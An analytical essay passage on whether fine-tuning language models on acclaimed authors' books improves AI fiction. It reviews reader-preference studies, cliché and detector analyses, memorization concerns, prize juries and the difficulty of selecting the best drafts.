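The most successful reward in Ryu and colleagues' table assesses answers sentence by sentence. Each criterion that the answer meets is worth one credit, split equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If three sentences all say that rye contains gluten, each gets a third of a credit, while the remark about northern Europe gets none. A judge then decides how much credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. In a test on 40 answers, the researchers could remove the least necessary 40% of sentences with almost no loss of coverage.

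This works because the rubric already lists most of what the answer needs. No such list exists for the scene in which Marta gives her mother her father's old answer. If a rubric had an item for that answer, "It was cold as ice" would get only half credit each time because it appears twice, and the soup on the table would probably get none. An editor would keep both instances of the line, and would keep the soup because it shows that Marta's mother still sets the table at noon.

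## Learning from good writers' texts instead of criteria

Nobody could have written a criterion for that soup in advance, but a developer could show a model the whole scene. Training on existing text uses the same cross-entropy loss as the reward models trained on edits, but the target is each word the author wrote, so training makes the model more likely to produce those words. This needs no rubric or judge, so it could work even if nobody can explain what makes the scene good.

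Models have already been trained on many excellent books, yet they still struggle to write compelling long fiction. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) notes that developers took serious legal risks to get modern books, and cites an internal exchange at Meta that described books as "actually more important than web data". Elkins hypothesizes that later training may be partly responsible for the struggle, because it discourages conflict and rewards following instructions literally.

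A developer can try to undo some of this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of texts. If the texts are all by one excellent author, the model might learn to write like that author.

### Thirty authors, thirty models

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson, and asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, to imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. Like the students in Style Mimic, the writers worked from 20 samples, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

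AI models did the same task, either with prompting alone or after fine-tuning. The prompted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same material as the writers. For fine-tuning, the researchers bought the books of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the excerpts. They left the passage that the writers had to recreate out of the training data.

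Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. The 28 writers were the expert readers, though nobody judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people were the general readers. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage, and the percentage is the corresponding chance that a reader picks it.

| Readers | AI method | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
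|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Prompting | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General | Prompting | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Expert | Fine-tuning | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Fine-tuning | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that experts chose the AI passage a little less than three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. If experts pick the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds of the AI winning are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the odds of the human winning are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, which is about 8.

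Even so, the experts picked the fine-tuned AI passages as better written 58% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%, compared with only 27% for the prompted ones. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since prompting involved three models and 50 authors, and fine-tuning one model and 30 authors, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Experts strongly preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human writers' as imitations (74%), but only slightly preferred them for writing quality (58%). The 58% is based on just 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human passages. The experts agreed fairly well about quality (kappa 0.67), so most of them seem to have favored the AI passage in some pairs and the human passage in others.

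In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) decide the winner of each pair by the majority vote of three experts. The human passage won 82.7% of pairs against prompted AI, and the fine-tuned AI won 62% of its pairs. These results come from the same experiment, so they aren't a replication.

### Fewer clichés or a better voice?

The experts may have changed their minds because fine-tuning removed flaws, added merits, or both. The researchers' explanation is mostly about flaws. Pangram, the AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the higher Pangram's score for AI authorship, the less the experts liked the text. Going from a score of 0 to 1 cut a passage's odds of winning on quality by a factor of about 7.5.

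To see whether clichés explained the link between Pangram's score and the experts' preferences, the researchers had a language model list possible clichés in each passage, and kept only those that two of the researchers had separately confirmed. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link before fine-tuning and a statistically insignificant 1.3% afterwards.

According to the paper's abstract, the reversal happened because fine-tuning eliminated quirks such as clichés. I think the figures support a weaker claim. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the link, and all three stylistic features the researchers measured accounted for about a quarter, so most of what experts disliked about detectable prose was something else. We can learn little from the figure for fine-tuned passages, because Pangram flagged only one of them, leaving hardly any variation to explain.

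Removing clichés could also leave a passage as flat as the dull one about Marta's bakery, and it's not obvious why experts would prefer such a passage to a talented writer's work. Their stated reasons suggest that they saw merits as well as a lack of clichés. One expert praised the "idiosyncratic narrative voice" of a fine-tuned model's imitation of Tony Tulathimutte, and thought its internet slang made the main character convincing. A general reader of the same pair found that passage hard to grasp and preferred the plainer one.

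Tulathimutte has published only two books, while the researchers had 22 by Haruki Murakami. Across the 30 authors, the amount of training text made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the AI. If GPT-4o had been learning each voice from scratch, more books should have helped. The model may already have been able to write in these voices, and fine-tuning may have made it do so reliably. In that case, it could write better than its ordinary prose suggested, and a few good examples were enough to get it to do so.

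Fine-tuning also introduced some ungrammatical or inconsistent sentences, so the researchers had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling, awkward phrasing and logical slips before anybody judged the passages. The human writers apparently had no copy-editor, so some of the AI's lead may come from proofreading. In a published pair that imitates Marilynne Robinson, for example, the human's passage mentions putting a "status" in the woods, evidently meaning a statue. The correction step also fits the asymmetry rather well, because the models learned the voice from examples and a short list of errors was enough to clean up their prose.

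### What the summaries gave away

The AI models wrote from summaries, so they didn't have to invent the content. One summary describes the end of Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, in which the narrator repeatedly watches a recording of a woman leaping from the North Tower on September 11. It includes the narrator's surprising response, admiration for the woman's beauty and courage. A summary of the scene with Marta and her mother would similarly include Marta giving her dead father's usual answer despite the heat, so a model would only have to find the words.

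The human writers had the same summaries, so the contest was fair in that respect. But supplying the summaries took away an advantage that good writers may have, since deciding what should happen is a large part of writing fiction. In the earlier test with a reward model trained on edits, AI writers also scored better when their prompts supplied more of the content.

The AI beat graduate students who were imitating Robinson and Moshfegh, not Robinson and Moshfegh. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, which introduces a conversation between two novelists about this research, describes the graduate students as preferring AI imitations "to the writers themselves", but the published study made no such comparison. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that readers could have found the originals online or remembered them, and would then have been biased towards them. One of the students who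 wrote the imitations told the researchers afterwards that time had been limited and that they had partly treated the task as paid labour. These writers may produce better work in their own voices.

Fine-tuned models may also benefit from memorization. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) shows that they can reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books from their earlier training. Researchers in the reader study checked that the passages didn't copy the original's wording, but a model could still rephrase a good image it had memorized.

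The most serious objection is that fine-tuning needs a body of work to imitate, and a new voice doesn't have one yet. The loss also rewards only the words the author chose, so if the model would write a better sentence than Robinson's, training pushes it back towards hers. Fine-tuning could bring a model up to the level of a great writer's typical paragraph, but nothing in the method trains it to write better than that.

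Chakrabarty and Dhillon defend the task by noting that many writers learn through imitation. The novelist Benjamin Nugent has said he spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. That's a good reason to take imitation seriously as a stage of learning. The harder part comes later, when a writer stops sounding like Saunders, and Saunders's books contain no examples of that.

Some critics go further and say that imitation can never amount to creation. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*, quotes the editors of an issue of the journal *Dædalus* in which they printed an AI-generated story. They wrote that AI can imitate voice, structure and even surprise, but that "generation is not imagination." This may be true, but it's a claim about how a text came to exist, so readers can't confirm or refute it from the text alone.

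### Beyond 450 words

The researchers chose short passages partly because they thought models couldn't yet sustain a long narrative. Elkins's experience supports this. In experiments that began before ChatGPT, Elkins and Jon Chun fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on individual authors and found that even voices as unusual as Faulkner's and Borges's were fairly easy to imitate. The models could manage dialogue and character for a page or two, but Elkins and Chun couldn't get them to stay coherent for longer.

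Elkins gives three reasons why longer fiction is harder:

- Events should be surprising when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is evasive.
- Later events should change what earlier details mean.
- Emotion has to work at the level of the word, the sentence, the scene and the whole plot at the same time.

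Marta's last line is a small example of a detail whose meaning changes. Her father's "It was cold as ice" and her own are fewer than 40 words apart, so both would fit into one training excerpt, but in a novel they might be 200 pages apart. The reader study cut every book into excerpts of at most 650 words, chosen so that each made sense alone, which removed the connections that Elkins describes. A model trained on such excerpts could learn how Austen writes a sentence but not how she prepares for Darcy's letter. Training on whole chapters or books might help, although it costs more and models learn less efficiently from very long examples.

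There is some evidence that structure is harder to imitate than style. When Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model only to imitate whole published stories, its own stories were nearly incoherent. But that model was far weaker than GPT-4o and had to learn from many authors at once, so the length of the stories may not have been the main problem.

Complaints about AI fiction also tend to be about flaws that a short passage can hide. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, lists missing subtext and predictable, moralistic endings among writers' concerns. A 450-word excerpt doesn't need an ending, so it can hide that last flaw. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that AI-generated literature is "both shallow and narrow".

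Most of that research used ordinary chatbots, and Elkins warns against treating their output as the limit of what a model can do. Elkins's laboratory is studying complete AI-generated novels, and preliminary results suggest that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people access it, prompt it and organise the work.

### Readers and juries in 2026

Newer tests mostly involve the general public. The reader study cites a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages. In the quiz, 54% preferred the AI passages, close to the 57% of general readers who preferred prompted AI in the study. The quiz supports the study's finding about general readers, but it can't confirm the more surprising finding about experts.

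Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and colleagues compared short stories by humans and AI. According to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), their results suggest that people are not good at telling the two apart and might be quite happy with AI fiction. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reports in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) that 1,682 people took part and that the study used six stories, three by human authors and three that an AI had based on them. Readers found the AI versions more immersive. However, the AI had again borrowed its plots from people, and three pairs of stories are too few to say much about AI fiction in general.

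Prize juries are closer to expert readers. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizes won with known or suspected AI help, includes Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, which allows AI use. In 2026 the organisers received 2,107 entries and counted 491 as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, but it contributed less to their entries than one might assume. The grand prize winner apparently used it only to invent the name of a fictional disease. Another winner started from material by ChatGPT, then corrected its pronouns and logic, added a scientific theme and changed the ending.

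Suspected cases are even harder to interpret. *Is It or Isn't It?* (Literary Hub, October 2026) discussed an article in *The Atlantic* according to which AI was probably involved in a story that won the Caine Prize, an award for African writing. If so, a jury of experts ranked AI-assisted prose above its human competitors. But the AI involvement is only suspected, and the suspicion doesn't establish how much of the story AI wrote.

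These results don't show how expert readers would judge the strongest models of late 2026. The experts in the reader study judged models from 2024, and the public's preferences don't reliably predict theirs, since the two groups disagreed sharply about prompted AI. A current model might do much better than 27% without any fine-tuning. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with current models, ideally using complete stories, original plots and human writers working in their own voices.

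### Someone still has to choose

A model that has learned from excellent texts still writes some passages that are better than others. In the reader study, the researchers checked passages for flaws and generated a new one if a passage left out required content or copied the original. Generating 20 passages for each author and keeping the best would probably have helped the AI, but the researchers didn't do this because somebody would have had to judge merit.

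Experts could choose the best passage, but they're expensive. The study paid them $75 to compare ten pairs for quality, or $7.50 a pair. Finding the best of 20 passages in a knockout takes 19 comparisons, which would cost $142.50 with one expert per pair. Training a model on an author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost less, a median of $81.

An automatic judge would be cheaper, but *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models do significantly worse when choosing between a human story and an AI one, because they tend to favour the AI's. A developer who used one to select from a fine-tuned model's output might end up with the passages that sounded least like the author. The paper's own reward model, trained partly on human-written stories, did better. Adding award-winning paragraphs to an edit-trained reward model, or published stories to the groups in *POLARIS*, similarly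 uses good texts to correct a judge or a training signal.

Another option is to measure how closely a draft resembles a good writer's work. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to write longer stories in the styles of classic authors. Its similarity measure can distinguish passages by the same author from passages by different ones. Such a measure could help pick the draft that sounds most like Robinson. But her weakest paragraph also sounds like Robinson, so a developer can't use the measure to judge which draft is good.

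Human choices have their own biases. En Shijima, another of the Hoshi winners, said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing", so the quality of such a story depends heavily on the chooser's taste. One of the expert readers learned that they had preferred AI passages, realised they had been "looking primarily for just readability", and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. A reward model trained on choices like that would teach a model to write easy-to-read passages.
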